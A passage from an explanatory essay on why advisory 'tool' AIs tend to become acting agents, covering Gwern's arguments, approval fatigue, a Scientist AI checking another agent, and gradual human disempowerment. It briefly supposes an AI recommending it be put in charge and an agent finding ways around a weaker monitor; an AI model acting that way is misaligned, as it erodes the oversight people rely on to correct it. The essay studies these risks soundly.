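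The protection is weakest when someone wants the advice to have a particular effect. Software without goals will still serve the goals of the company that runs it, and Google has already shown that it can move traffic by changing how it ranks routes. Users can also misuse advice. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that someone could ask a Scientist AI for help with a weapon or with propaganda to influence an election.

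### The pressure to let the system act

Even if advice is safer, people may not be content with it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will win out over tools because they are more useful and learn better. Drivers, for example, would rather be driven to their destination than be given good directions.

Part of the argument is about speed. If a human takes a share h of the time a task requires, and the software's part becomes s times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

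1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a person accounts for half the time a task takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. The better the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. The person may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, players once improved on the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won.

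Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can test its ideas and choose which data to collect. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. In principle, an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always choose not to act.

That last point is about performance, not safety. A company might accept a slightly less capable system if a more capable one could ruin the company, and Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents. Language models also gained much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. But a programmer can still turn one into an agent by adding a short loop that prompts the model for its next action and carries it out. Bengio and his co-authors warn that a user could turn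 a Scientist AI into an agent in the same way.

The temptation to let an advisory program act is familiar from ordinary office work. A system administrator in the discussion under Karnofsky's post described how he automates a task. He first writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. An AI could also recommend this step itself. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan is one of the most powerful resources available, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

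### Agents that buy and book

AI companies are now following this path with their own products. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says they are doing so because agents make business sense and users want them. In 2026, a personal agent can buy things and book appointments for people, where a chatbot would once have given them a list of options.

An agent can still ask for approval before each action, but reviewing every request becomes tiresome. Suppose it proposes 40 actions a day, and one in 200 is a bad idea. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each proposal will need 20 minutes a day to catch one mistake every five days. After approving a hundred good proposals in a row, she may well start approving them without reading them. Gwern similarly argues that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

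Most users would probably prefer to give a general permission, such as spending up to $60 a week on groceries, and review that rule instead of each recommendation. This can be an improvement, because setting a rule makes users think about the total they are willing to spend. But each rule covers only one user's spending, so if a million agents with sensible rules all order from the same cheap supplier, or book the same restaurant, no user will have approved the combined result.

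Delegation also increases a company's power because people refuse its advice less often. In the invented city where 60 percent of drivers use one app and a fifth of them ignore its advice, the company can move 14.4 percent of trips. If the app's users switched to self-driving cars that always took the recommended route, it could move 18 percent. Passengers who could read or sleep on the way might also tolerate longer detours. If half of all trips then had an acceptable alternative, the company could move 30 percent. A city that wanted to keep cars away from schools would benefit from these vehicles too, if it could choose their routes.

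Another machine could take over the reviewing. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software update and a Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. This would avoid most of the delay caused by human review. Bengio and his co-authors say the Scientist AI would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find ways around it. People would still have to decide which harms it should look for and how much risk to accept.

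### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could slowly lose control without any AI seizing it, unlike the sudden takeovers in many accounts of AI catastrophe. Governments and companies have to take some account of people's interests partly because they depend on people, for example as workers. If AI does more of the work and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so do the laws and other formal means by which people exercise control. This could happen without any single dramatic advance in AI.

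Something similar happened on a small scale to the streets that became shortcuts. Commuters had stayed off them because only locals knew the routes. Within a few years, routing apps changed that, though no one had decided to open those streets to commuters. Each new user just found it convenient not to need local knowledge.

The larger argument is more speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. By its account, the scenarios predict that institutions will drift away from serving human interests and that this will be effectively irreversible. The traffic case gives some reason to doubt that it must be, because residents noticed the change and towns restored some of the lost protection.

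Routing apps had replaced drivers' knowledge of the roads, but those towns still had voters who could complain, officials who could count cars and police who could stand at a junction. If a town also relied on AI to sort residents' complaints, analyse the traffic counts and draft its rules, it would have fewer independent ways to find out that the advice was wrong.
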